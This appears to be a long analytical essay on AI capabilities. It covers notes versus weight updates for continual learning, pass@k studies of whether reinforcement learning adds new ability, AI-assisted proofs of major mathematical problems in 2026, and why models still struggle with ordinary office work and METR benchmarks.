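The zeros exaggerate how badly memory failed. With the full history, GPT-5-mini got 58% of the individual shopping decisions right. Each shopping task has six purchases, and if their outcomes were independent, the chance of getting all six right would be about 4% (0.58^6). A travel plan has 30 slots for each new traveller, and one mistake can make the whole plan fail. The main comparison also has no condition in which the model simply receives the right facts from earlier sessions, so the results don't show how many failures came from bad memory and how many from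 bad planning, though He and colleagues found examples of both.

A later test suggests that the model matters more than the type of memory. *Harness the Memory* (2026) reran the travel tasks using Qwen3-8B with several kinds of memory. With credit for partly correct plans, every version scored between 2.6% and 4.0%. GPT-5-mini with its full history had scored 52% on the same measure. This supports the view that notes will become more useful as models improve, and it is a reason for caution about drawing broad conclusions from the July study of the smaller model.

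### The case for better notes

Developers train new models every few months, with better general skills each time. According to this argument, a model in a particular job needs to add only local knowledge, which fits in notes. Suppose a model with a million-token window reserves half of it for notes and writes 10,000 tokens of them a day. It can work for 50 days before the space runs out, or well over a year if it writes only 1,000 tokens a day and keeps the details on disk. By then a better model will have replaced it, read the notes and shortened them.

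Developers can also train models to take better notes. They could have one copy of a model do a task and write notes, give the notes to a fresh copy, and reward the note-writing if the second copy does well on related tasks. A note can also be a working program, like the pathfinding tool that GPT-6 Astra wrote for itself in ARC-AGI-3. The next copy can then use the program without having to learn the skill.

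Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects ordinary scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Dwarkesh Patel, who complains that models never improve at a job, fairly describes this position in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. As with Aschenbrenner's new hire, the idea is that a model could become useful by keeping its first six months of work in its context window. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute, six months of 40-hour weeks comes to about 6 million tokens. At the 500 a minute that the *Think Fast* results implied, it comes to about 31 million. Windows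 of that size are some way beyond today's but don't seem absurd.

### The case that a skill won't fit in a note

Patel doesn't think a bigger context window would be enough. He argues that people compress their experience when they learn, which helps them see what different cases have in common. A model that keeps a complete record of its work has no need to compress it. He also doubits that skill in short tasks carries over to very long histories, and cites Amodei's remark that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on longer ones. Developers can address this by training on longer contexts, but training on six months of work at a time would be slow and expensive.

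He also considers it wasteful that models learn nothing lasting from running for users, which by his estimate takes 30% to 50% of a leading developer's computation. Notes written for one client don't help another. An update to the weights could combine lessons from millions of jobs, including lessons nobody would think to write down.

In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) base a similar argument on psychology's distinction between long-term memory for facts and events and long-term memory for skills and habits. If a system can only add notes, the collection will either grow without limit or lose important details as the system condenses it. And if the world changes enough, a fixed model may no longer be able to use its notes well. Dorovatas and colleagues propose using both kinds of memory, with notes for immediate use and occasional,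 careful updates to the weights, somewhat as sleep seems to help people consolidate what they have learned.

The accountant's system can easily store a note that a certain client pays two invoices in one transfer. It is much harder to write down how an experienced accountant senses that an explanation for a missing receipt is false. People who think stored notes can replace learning can reply that a good model already has most of that judgement and needs only the details of the case. This is plausible for accounting, which many books and web pages describe, but less so for work that few people have described.

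So far, the experiments favour notes for facts but don't settle whether notes or training works better for skills. Training clearly gave Qwen3-8B an ability it had lacked in the email tasks, but no one has run the same comparison on a leading model. The model's size matters because a stronger model can follow a short written procedure to do competent work that a weak one can't manage even with detailed instructions.

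### Douglas's forecast in December 2026

The most useful recent evidence is *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026), which tested 11 models in 17 combinations of model and harness. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in the same job. In one task, an engineer's assistant compares two versions of a chip design, diagnoses a fault, repairs it, checks the security of the result and writes a warning for customers. A system must complete each assignment to reach the next. All the models had fixed weights but could keep notes and skills from one task to the next.

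Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, did best. It completed 42.2% of the assignments with one attempt at each. When it could revise failed work after feedback, it completed 47.7%, and it finished all five assignments in 23.3% of the tasks.

These scores don't measure learning directly. Failing an early assignment counts as failing all the later ones, and the team acknowledges that it did not run the systems with their memories wiped between tasks. Opus 5 passed 66% of the second assignments it reached, then 69%, 85% and 70% of the next three. Its pass rate didn't decline, perhaps because earlier work helped, or perhaps just because the harder tasks had already dropped out.

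If "solved" means that a model learns a job about as well as a capable new employee, Douglas's forecast has very probably failed. The systems in the October test improved only through notes, in routines that developers had largely designed. The exam did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may well score higher, but without the missing control, a higher score would not show that they had learned more. Douglas can point to the word "satisfying", since companies already get useful work from models with notes. But on *Continual Learning Bench*, even the best system closed only a quarter of its gap to a perfect score through experience. Amodei's forecast was more cautious and had no date, so it is hard to check.

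### An experiment that would decide it

A convincing test would start with a job that has no good manual and requires skills a leading model lacks. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that many benchmarks supply a history and ask questions about it, which tests whether the system can retrieve old information but gives it nothing to learn. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) sets stricter conditions: nobody tells the system when one task ends and another begins, nothing resets the world, and learning continues throughout. The October exam fails the first two conditions because it announces each assignment and reloads the software for each new task.

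Researchers would then put four copies of the same model through months of this work, with the same feedback and budget. The first would lose its memory every day. The second would start each day with a complete list of the relevant facts but no experience. The third would keep its own history and notes, and the fourth would also update its weights. At the end, researchers would test all four on new cases and on their old abilities.

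If the copy with notes did no better than the copy with the list of facts, its experience would have given it information but no new skill. If it did better, and kept pace with the copy that updated its weights, then notes would be enough for that job, and the lack of weight updates would be a poor reason to expect AGI to take longer. If the copy with notes stopped improving while the copy that updated its weights kept improving and retained its old abilities, Patel would be right that the learning has to go back into the weights.

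## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or brings out what was there

Some researchers think reinforcement learning mostly makes a model do reliably what it could already do now and then, because there is usually nothing to reinforce until the model succeeds at least occasionally. Others think it builds abilities the model didn't have.

If the first group is right, a base model (one fresh from pretraining) has a lot of unused ability, much as Aschenbrenner claimed. If the second group is right, the later training adds new ability, and describing that training as lifting a limit is misleading.

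### Counting attempts

Researchers mostly argue about this using pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a pass@128 of 1 − 0.98^128, or about 92%. In practice nobody knows *p*, so researchers generate *n* attempts, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from the *n* would include a correct one:

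pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The average over a test estimates the share of problems the model can solve within *k* tries.

Training can raise this score for one attempt but lower it for many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 11% and its average pass@128 is 96%. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises to 45%, but its average pass@128 falls to 50%.

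### When the base model overtakes

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained with reinforcement learning, using tests of maths, programming and reasoning about images. The trained versions were clearly better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On a maths test called Minerva, the original 32-billion-weight model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts.

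The gap grew as training went on. These are the scores of a 7-billion-weight model on competition maths problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

AIME 2024, a school mathematics contest, has 30 questions. A base model of this size solved 23 of them at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

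Some of these successes may have been lucky guesses, because a base model gets full credit for ending on the right number even if the rest of what it writes is nonsense. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once.

Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers were lucky guesses. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions each model had solved, meaning those it got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed questions that the model sometimes got right without any reasoning. The base model then had sound solutions to five of six hard questions, not counting one unclear case,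 and the trained model to four of six. They found the same pattern in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and a guess is very unlikely to pass. The programming results are the most convincing, since the AIME check covers only a handful of questions.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, also found that after reinforcement learning, models stopped solving more questions than they newly solved. However, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and some became solvable during training. This alone is weak evidence, because a model with a 0.2% chance per attempt fails 256 times in a row about 60% of the time and could easily succeed in the next 256 without training. A second experiment avoided this weakness by training only on questions the model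 had failed in all eight attempts. Pass@256 on the whole test rose above the base model's, whereas training on questions the model already answered well tended to lower it. So at least part of the narrowing comes from training on questions that are too easy.

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, clearly did widen the range of problems a model could solve. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, beat its base model at every value of *k*.

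### Learning to combine skills

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can add ability comes from an artificial task. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 25 functions that change a string of letters, each with a meaningless name such as func_16. One removes repeated neighbouring letters and another removes vowels, so applying both to "balloon" gives "balon" and then "bln". The model first learned each function separately. The researchers then hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions, rewarding only correct final answers.

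Afterwards the model could solve some longer chains of functions that it had not practised combining. Its accuracy on chains of three rose from about 5% to 30%, and on chains of four from 1% to 15%. There was almost no improvement from reinforcement learning on single functions, or from fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions to the two-function problems. Fine-tuning never got it above 2.6% on chains of three.

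On chains of five, the pass@*k* results were also the reverse of Yue's. The trained model led by 4 points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. On the easiest problems, the lead shrank with more attempts, as Yue had found. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies missed new skills because they used tests on which base models already did well given enough tries. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on three-number puzzles rose from 17% to 35%, but only if the model had already learned the puzzle's basic arithmetic steps.

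The skill may not have been new to Llama, which must have seen many nested functions in pretraining. Before the reinforcement learning, more than half of its failures on chains of three functions came from ignoring the nesting altogether, perhaps because it had just been fine-tuned on over 100,000 examples with only one function each. The reinforcement learning may have partly restored a habit that this fine-tuning had suppressed. In a similar experiment with chains of algebra problems, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning brought no improvement unless the model had first seen some worked examples of chaining. With those examples, it extended the skill to longer chains.

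*Composition-RL* (2026) took a similar approach with ordinary maths problems, linking them so that each answer was needed for the next problem. A model with 30 billion weights scored 78% on chains of three after training on linked pairs, compared with 58% after training on the original problems. This makes it seem less likely that the string results were a quirk of an artificial task, but the scores are averages over attempts, so better reliability could also explain the gain.

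### Getting the first success

Reinforcement learning often fails on hard problems because none of the model's attempts succeed. GRPO, the most common method in these studies, has the model attempt each problem several times, then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If every attempt fails, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, the chance of at least one success is 1.6% with 16 attempts and 40% with 512.

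That helps explain the results of longer training. ProRL, a 2025 project at Nvidia, ran reinforcement learning for thousands of steps, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026) cites it as evidence that reasoning can keep improving for that long. But *BroRL* (2025) reports that a model trained this way had stopped improving after 3,000 steps, and that more steps with 16 attempts per problem eventually made it worse. With 512 attempts per problem, it began improving again. ProRL is also an imperfect test of what reinforcement learning does by itself, because its starting model had already been trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1.

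Developers can also give partial credit. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes programming tasks that a base model failed on every attempt. The researchers first rewarded programs for each test they passed, which raised the share of fully correct programs from zero to less than 1%. They then rewarded only fully correct programs. The model barely improved for about 450 steps, then learned the task and solved nearly all the problems. It is hard to describe this training as making existing successes more frequent, because the base model had none, though it must already have been able to write programs that passed some of the tests.

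### Reasoning without further training

Another way to test what a base model can do is to change how its answers are sampled while leaving its weights alone. A model assigns a probability to every possible complete answer. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) raised these probabilities to the fourth power and rescaled them, so an answer that was twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely.

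The common practice of low-temperature sampling instead sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose an answer can start with token *a* or token *b*. Only one complete answer starts with *a*, and it has a probability of 40%. Two start with *b*, at 30% each. Low-temperature sampling weights *a* by 0.4⁴ and *b* by 0.6⁴, so it starts with *b* 84% of the time. Karan and Du's method weights *a* by 0.4⁴ and *b* by 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so it starts with *a* 61% of the time, because *a* leads to the most probable complete answer.

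Nobody can list every possible answer, so their program approximates the result. It has the model write a stretch of text, picks a random point, and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then compares how probable the two versions are to decide whether to keep the new one. It repeats the rewriting and comparison ten times before moving on to the next stretch. The program gets no information about whether an answer is right. The table shows its results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model built for maths.

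| Method | MATH500 (competition maths) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

This is good evidence of unused ability, since the weights never changed. But 19 of the 25 points gained on MATH500 came from low-temperature sampling, a setting anyone can change. The full method uses nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), a later attempt to improve the method, used the same three small models, so these results don't show how much the method would help a large one.

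In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences that reasoning models write into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they found a pattern of internal activity that made the base model take that kind of step. They then had the base model write while the reasoning model processed the same text. When the two models predicted different next tokens, they used the reasoning model's internal activity to choose which kind of step to push the base model towards.

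For models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the gap in test scores between the base and trained models, although the software intervened on only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For distilled models it recovered 11%, which fits Yue's finding that distillation adds something the base model lacks. Random patterns of activity made the base model worse, so the particular patterns mattered.

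The title is slightly too strong, however. The base model could carry out the steps, but it needed the trained model to determine when to use them. Learning when to use a skill is a real improvement, just as a bookkeeper who can check subtotals does better work after learning when to check them. The method also recovered only about 50 to 60% of the difference for the two largest models on harder maths, so training may have added something else as well.

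### At a trillion weights

Most of these studies used models hundreds of times smaller than the largest ones. The best published test at large scale is *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, July 2026), which applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion weights. The model's pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept climbing. Tang, Cao and colleagues describe this as discovery followed by sharpening, so in their view both sides of the dispute are partly right.

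Some of the early rise could come from learning to present answers properly rather than from new ability, since *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) notes that base models often make formatting errors. Tang and colleagues call pretraining a "rigid upper bound", but their experiment doesn't establish this. The plateau shows where one training run stopped widening the range of problems the model could solve, and they list the choice of problems and a limit of 64,000 tokens as other possible causes.

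Size clearly helped. After the same kind of training, the trillion-weight model scored 83% on AIME 2025, while one with 104 billion weights scored 64% despite training for more steps. This suggests that reinforcement learning achieves more with a better base model, but it doesn't show whether the training added ability or brought out what was already there.

### What this says about frontier models

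Only the companies can run Yue's comparison on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because they haven't released the base models. The training of these two systems is also far longer than in the studies, and mostly unpublished. It probably mixes reinforcement learning with imitation of good solutions, and imitation can add ability even if reinforcement learning alone doesn't. A ceiling found in a small open model after a few hundred training steps is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling in these systems.

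Frontier models also learn to use tools over many steps, and the case that reinforcement learning adds ability is somewhat better there. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that it widened the range of questions a 7-billion-parameter model could answer when each search depended on the result of the last, but not the range of self-contained maths problems the model could solve. The experiment was small, with 200 training problems and one search tool.

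Long tasks might be different because errors compound. In the earlier 50-step example, a model that gets 99% of steps right finishes more often than not. A base model that gets only 50% right would finish about once in a quadrillion attempts, too rarely for any realistic number of attempts to produce a success. If training raised the model from 50% to 99%, it would only have made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, yet the model could now often finish a job that was practically impossible before. Whether training added ability then depends on whether ability is measured by single steps or by finished jobs.

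### Once in a thousand tries

Whether one success in a thousand tries should count as an ability depends partly on how much information is needed to select the good answer. Picking it out of a thousand takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). Getting one particular 500-token answer from Harding and Sharadin's random model, UNIFORM, would take about 8,300 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The model that succeeds once in a thousand tries therefore supplies nearly all of the information itself, and in that sense the ability is mostly there.

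But something has to supply those last 10 bits. In programming, a set of tests can do it, so the user can pay for a thousand attempts and get one that works. Many cyber attacks can be tested in the same way, so anyone assessing that risk should count a rare success as an ability. The accountant with a missing payment has no such test, and wanted the system itself to pick out the right explanation.

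The rare successes of base models are good evidence that pretraining gives later training a lot to work with. AGI would still need that later training, because most jobs have no automatic test that could pick out the rare correct answer.

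## Whether systems that prove theorems can do ordinary work

Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, comes with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. In late 2026, AI systems settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, often writing their proofs in Lean. During the same months, AI agents inside OpenAI and Google failed about one in five research tasks that take a person 10 or 15 minutes.

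### The results

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, holds that all the zeros of a certain function that control how the prime numbers are distributed lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

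Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, which concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Mathematicians have a quick way to calculate the determinant of a large table, but the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that there is none for the permanent.

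The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the bounds in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Anthropic proved that computing the permanent of a table with *n* rows takes at least exp(*c* · (log *n*)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications, where *c* is a constant. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. A polynomial such as *n*^10 equals exp(10 log *n*), and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log *n*, so no polynomial number of operations is enough.

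The next day OpenAI proved that the work needed to multiply two such tables grows roughly as *n*^(9/4). In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had never expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the central open problem of his field.

### How the runs worked

Anthropic has published the most detail about two runs from August 2026. One was an earlier, unsuccessful attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, and the other produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The table compares them with Alpöge's project.

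| | Riemann attempt, August | Fermat, August | Riemann proof, October–November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Unreleased research version of Claude | Internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Internal version of Claude |
| Time | A day and a half for the second, successful push | 11 days | About six weeks |
| Output tokens | 31 million | About 6 billion | – |
| Agents | About 60 | Dozens | – |
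| Human direction | Mostly encouragement | Occasional priorities | A mathematician chose the main approach |

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, started the August attempt by asking the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and this time it coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's arguments. They proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from 41.6%, but did not prove the hypothesis.

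Most of Sumner's other messages were encouragement such as "keep going". Anthropic thinks they helped because the model had at first written sceptically about its chances, possibly because its training text describes open problems as extremely hard. If that is right, the model's scepticism was a limit that someone with no knowledge of the subject removed with a few words.

The Fermat run was more translation than discovery, since Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995. The agents had to express his proof in Lean, along with much of the mathematics it rests on. They proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines. People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal and a few instructions about priorities.

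Earlier attempts at Fermat had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then switched to Prove2Me, a platform from a group at Columbia University. The platform keeps a shared graph of which theorems depend on which others. An agent could look up what still needed proving and search plain-language descriptions for theorems to reuse.

The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* says that the same weights failed and then succeeded, and that only the platform changed. That goes further than Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, which doesn't state that the earlier attempts used the same model. It also mentions a new harness, and about 7% of the finished proof came from the failed attempts. Still, Anthropic credits the shared graph with making up for the agents' failing memory, so this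 is probably another case where better records let a model use ability it already had.

The budget of six billion tokens was also very large. At 500 tokens a minute, the rate that the *Think Fast* results implied, it equals about 100 years of full-time human work. At GPT-6 Astra's list price for output, it would cost $300,000, far more than anyone would spend on an ordinary task such as a bank reconciliation.

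Alpöge gave far more direction than Sumner did. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes combining two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, then guiding the model to the matching setting for the real problem. The model then supplied steps that astonished him, including the length of a chain of constructions that the argument depends on. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments in his proof.

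It is unclear how much the expert contributed to the difference between August and November. The later model may have been stronger, and OpenAI had proved a weaker form of the hypothesis on 6 October, the date Alpöge's timeline begins. Nobody has published a run of the same model on the same problem without a mathematician.

### What models were not supposed to be able to do

A year earlier, critics had good reason to doubt that language models could do original mathematics. In October 2025 OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but Marcus pointed out in *Erdosgate* that the model had found existing solutions on the web. Seven months later an OpenAI model resolved a fairly well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points. Since September 2026, AI has helped solve hundreds of long-standing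 problems.

These results refute the claim that language models can only repeat or rearrange what people have already worked out. Critics often express this claim by calling the models "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper that describes them as stitching together likely words without reference to meaning. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) uses the phrase as a joke. A proof can't settle whether a model grasps meaning in a philosopher's sense, but it does show that models can make major discoveries even if they lack that grasp.

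A lot of excellent human mathematics could fairly be described as combining known ideas in new ways, so a critic who says models only do this hasn't identified a limit that matters much for AGI. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that OpenAI's proof of the weaker hypothesis used many things that people had toyed with but never put together.

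LeCun's argument that errors must compound also fails here, because Lean rejected faulty steps and the agents could fix them. But Lean can't check whether a theorem is worth proving or whether an unproved statement is true. To judge this, the agents reviewed one another's statements before starting work and caught several false ones.

Forecasters did badly too. About five weeks before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao guessed that the Riemann hypothesis might be proved in 2050, and the forecast on one forecasting site was still 2035 in the final week. People who were this wrong about mathematics might also be wrong about office work, by expecting progress that is either too fast or too slow.

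### What OpenAI and Google see in their own offices

The best evidence on ordinary use comes from the AI companies. OpenAI published data in September 2026 on how often its AI succeeded at its researchers' tasks, grouped by task length, and updated the data in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. Naam calculates in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's own figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools.

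Naam estimates that METR's benchmark implies times of roughly nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long) and six hours for Google (41 times as long) at the same success rate. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict.

Some of this gap arises because METR times people who have never seen the project, while OpenAI's researchers know their own work well. Naam accepts that an expert may be up to ten times faster than METR's newcomers, so a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could take a newcomer about 160. On that basis, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about three-fold and Google's 41-fold gap to about four-fold. Ten is an upper estimate, so the real gap is probably larger than this, but it is still much smaller than Naam's headline figures.

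The slower growth is harder to explain by differences in how tasks are timed. Researchers may be handing over vaguer and harder requests as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate at any given task length. Or the benchmark may increasingly reward skills that real research doesn't need. We can't tell from the published rates which explanation is right. OpenAI's researchers value their agents highly, but if they must check 16-minute tasks and redo one in five, they are still far from being able to hand over a month's work.

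This is also research at AI companies, where much of the work is code and the staff are unusually good at using the tools, so an accountant's office might benefit less from them.

### Workplace tests

GPT-6 Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score on AutomationBench, the test of professional tasks mentioned earlier, and still failed most of it. Claude Fable 5.1 also made a big jump, to 31.4% from Fable 5's 17.4%. OpenAI reports other results that bear on office work:

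| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Moving databases between systems (OpenAI's own tasks) | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| Data science (OpenAI's own tasks) | 30.5% | 40.9% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Code that a project's maintainer would accept (FrontierCode 1.1 Main) | 47.5% | 53.3% |
| Design (OpenAI's own tasks) | 47.4% | 50.0% |

The database score rose by 21 points and the design score by less than 3. A program can check whether a database still works after a move, while the quality of a design is partly a matter of taste. This gap would be expected if training mostly improves checkable skills, but five tests are too few to establish it, and each has its own scale of difficulty.

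The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole freelance projects, such as animations and architectural plans, and people judge whether a client would accept the results. When the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched it in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. That figure is far too old to describe current systems. In May 2026 Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, guessed that Claude Mythos would score under 20% and perhaps under 10%, but he had no test result to base this on, and better models have appeared since.

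A fair comparison with mathematics also has to count the failures. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten new mathematical results from a pre-release version of Astra, each for less than $2,000 in tokens. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems it had tried. If it tried 200 in total, its success rate was 5%. That would still be a great success in mathematics, because the failures cost only money. An assistant that got one invoice in twenty right would be useless, so part of the contrast between theorems and office work comes from judging them by different standards.

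### Complaints about METR's tasks

Much of the expectation that AI will soon do ordinary work rests on METR's time horizons, and critics have attacked the tasks behind them.

Marcus objects that METR's headline figure requires success only half the time. METR also publishes a figure for 80% success. For Claude Mythos Preview, the task lengths were about 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80%. Fitting METR's formula to both and extending the curve gives about 50 minutes at 95% and 10 minutes at 99%. The data can't support these last two estimates, since measuring 99% reliability would require hundreds of tasks with almost no faulty ones, but the estimates show how much the task length depends on the required success rate. A model that succeeds half the time needs about two attempts if someone can easily check the work, but if an accountant sends its results straight to clients, half the clients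 get something wrong.

Marcus also complains that the tasks cover only software, and he expects the methods behind the recent gains to work best in fields like coding and mathematics, where programs can verify the answer. In July 2025, METR applied its method to other fields and found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were tens of times shorter than those for software, but were growing at a broadly similar rate. This partly answers Marcus, because a field that starts far behind but improves at the same rate will reach the same level a few years later, although systems will do that work poorly until then.

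The writer Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. His best material comes from METR. Its original paper listed five ways in which its tasks differ from real ones:

- A program scores the result, which leaves less room for open-ended work and judgement.
- No other people or agents get in the way.
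- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- A single mistake rarely ruins the outcome.
- Little changes unless the model changes it.

METR also rated its tasks for messiness, and no model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline. But METR found in the same paper that models were improving at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves. Messiness is therefore a stronger reason to lower estimates of what models can do now than to expect progress to stop.

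His attack on the human timings is less convincing. He is right that METR had only about three successful timings per task, from people it found mainly through its staff's contacts. He also finds it bizarre that METR paid them by the hour, since slow workers earned more. But METR also paid bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest. Suppose the average time on a task is ten hours. Someone who finishes first in eight hours gets eight hours' pay plus bonuses worth another 15, or nearly three times the normal hourly rate. Taking 18 hours would earn the same total. And if everyone were equally slow, the horizons would be too long, but their doubling time would stay the same.

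Public solutions are a bigger worry, because models could have learned them in training. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 task families in the main set and found solutions on the web for 11 of them. Memorised solutions would inflate some results and not others, and could affect the trend if newer models have memorised more.

METR's staff have mostly conceded the uncertainty. David Rein stressed that "extremely noisy" was meant literally, and Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR has also tested the effect of automatic scoring. In August 2025 it reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed the projects' own tests on 38% of 18 programming tasks, but none of its solutions was ready for a maintainer to accept. GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierCode suggests that models have since become much better at work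 that has to satisfy a person, though the two tests aren't directly comparable. Some of METR's newer tasks have no automatic score.

### Missing records, lopsided training or missing ability

There are three main explanations for why models do so much better at theorems than at office work. They make different predictions about what would happen if a company gave a model months of its records and full access to its systems:

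| Explanation | What the records and access would do | Where the model would still fail |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks context, access and memory | Improve nearly every kind of work at once, without further training | Where the relevant facts are in nobody's records |
| Its training favours checkable answers | Help most with work that a program can check, such as matching a ledger to a bank statement | On judgements that no program can grade, until people grade enough of them for training |
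| It lacks general ability | Help with cases like those in the records or the training data | On unfamiliar cases, including those a program can check |

*Context, access and memory.* A model usually starts each session like Aschenbrenner's new hire, without the project knowledge that makes an expert much faster. The Fermat run improved greatly once the agents had a good shared record. Finding information in long records is no longer much of an obstacle. When OpenAI hid eight similar passages in conversations of 500,000 to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% at retrieving the right one, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

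But that test specifies what the model should look for. The accountant needs a system that remembers, without a prompt, that this client once paid two invoices in one transfer. Agents at OpenAI presumably already have access to the code they work on, so lack of access probably isn't the whole problem there. Patel would add that even a complete set of records can't replace learning from the work.

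Training is the explanation that best fits the uneven gains. Astra's scores on professional tasks also rose sharply after OpenAI gave it what the company calls "targeted training for professional environments", though OpenAI changed other things at the same time. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test.

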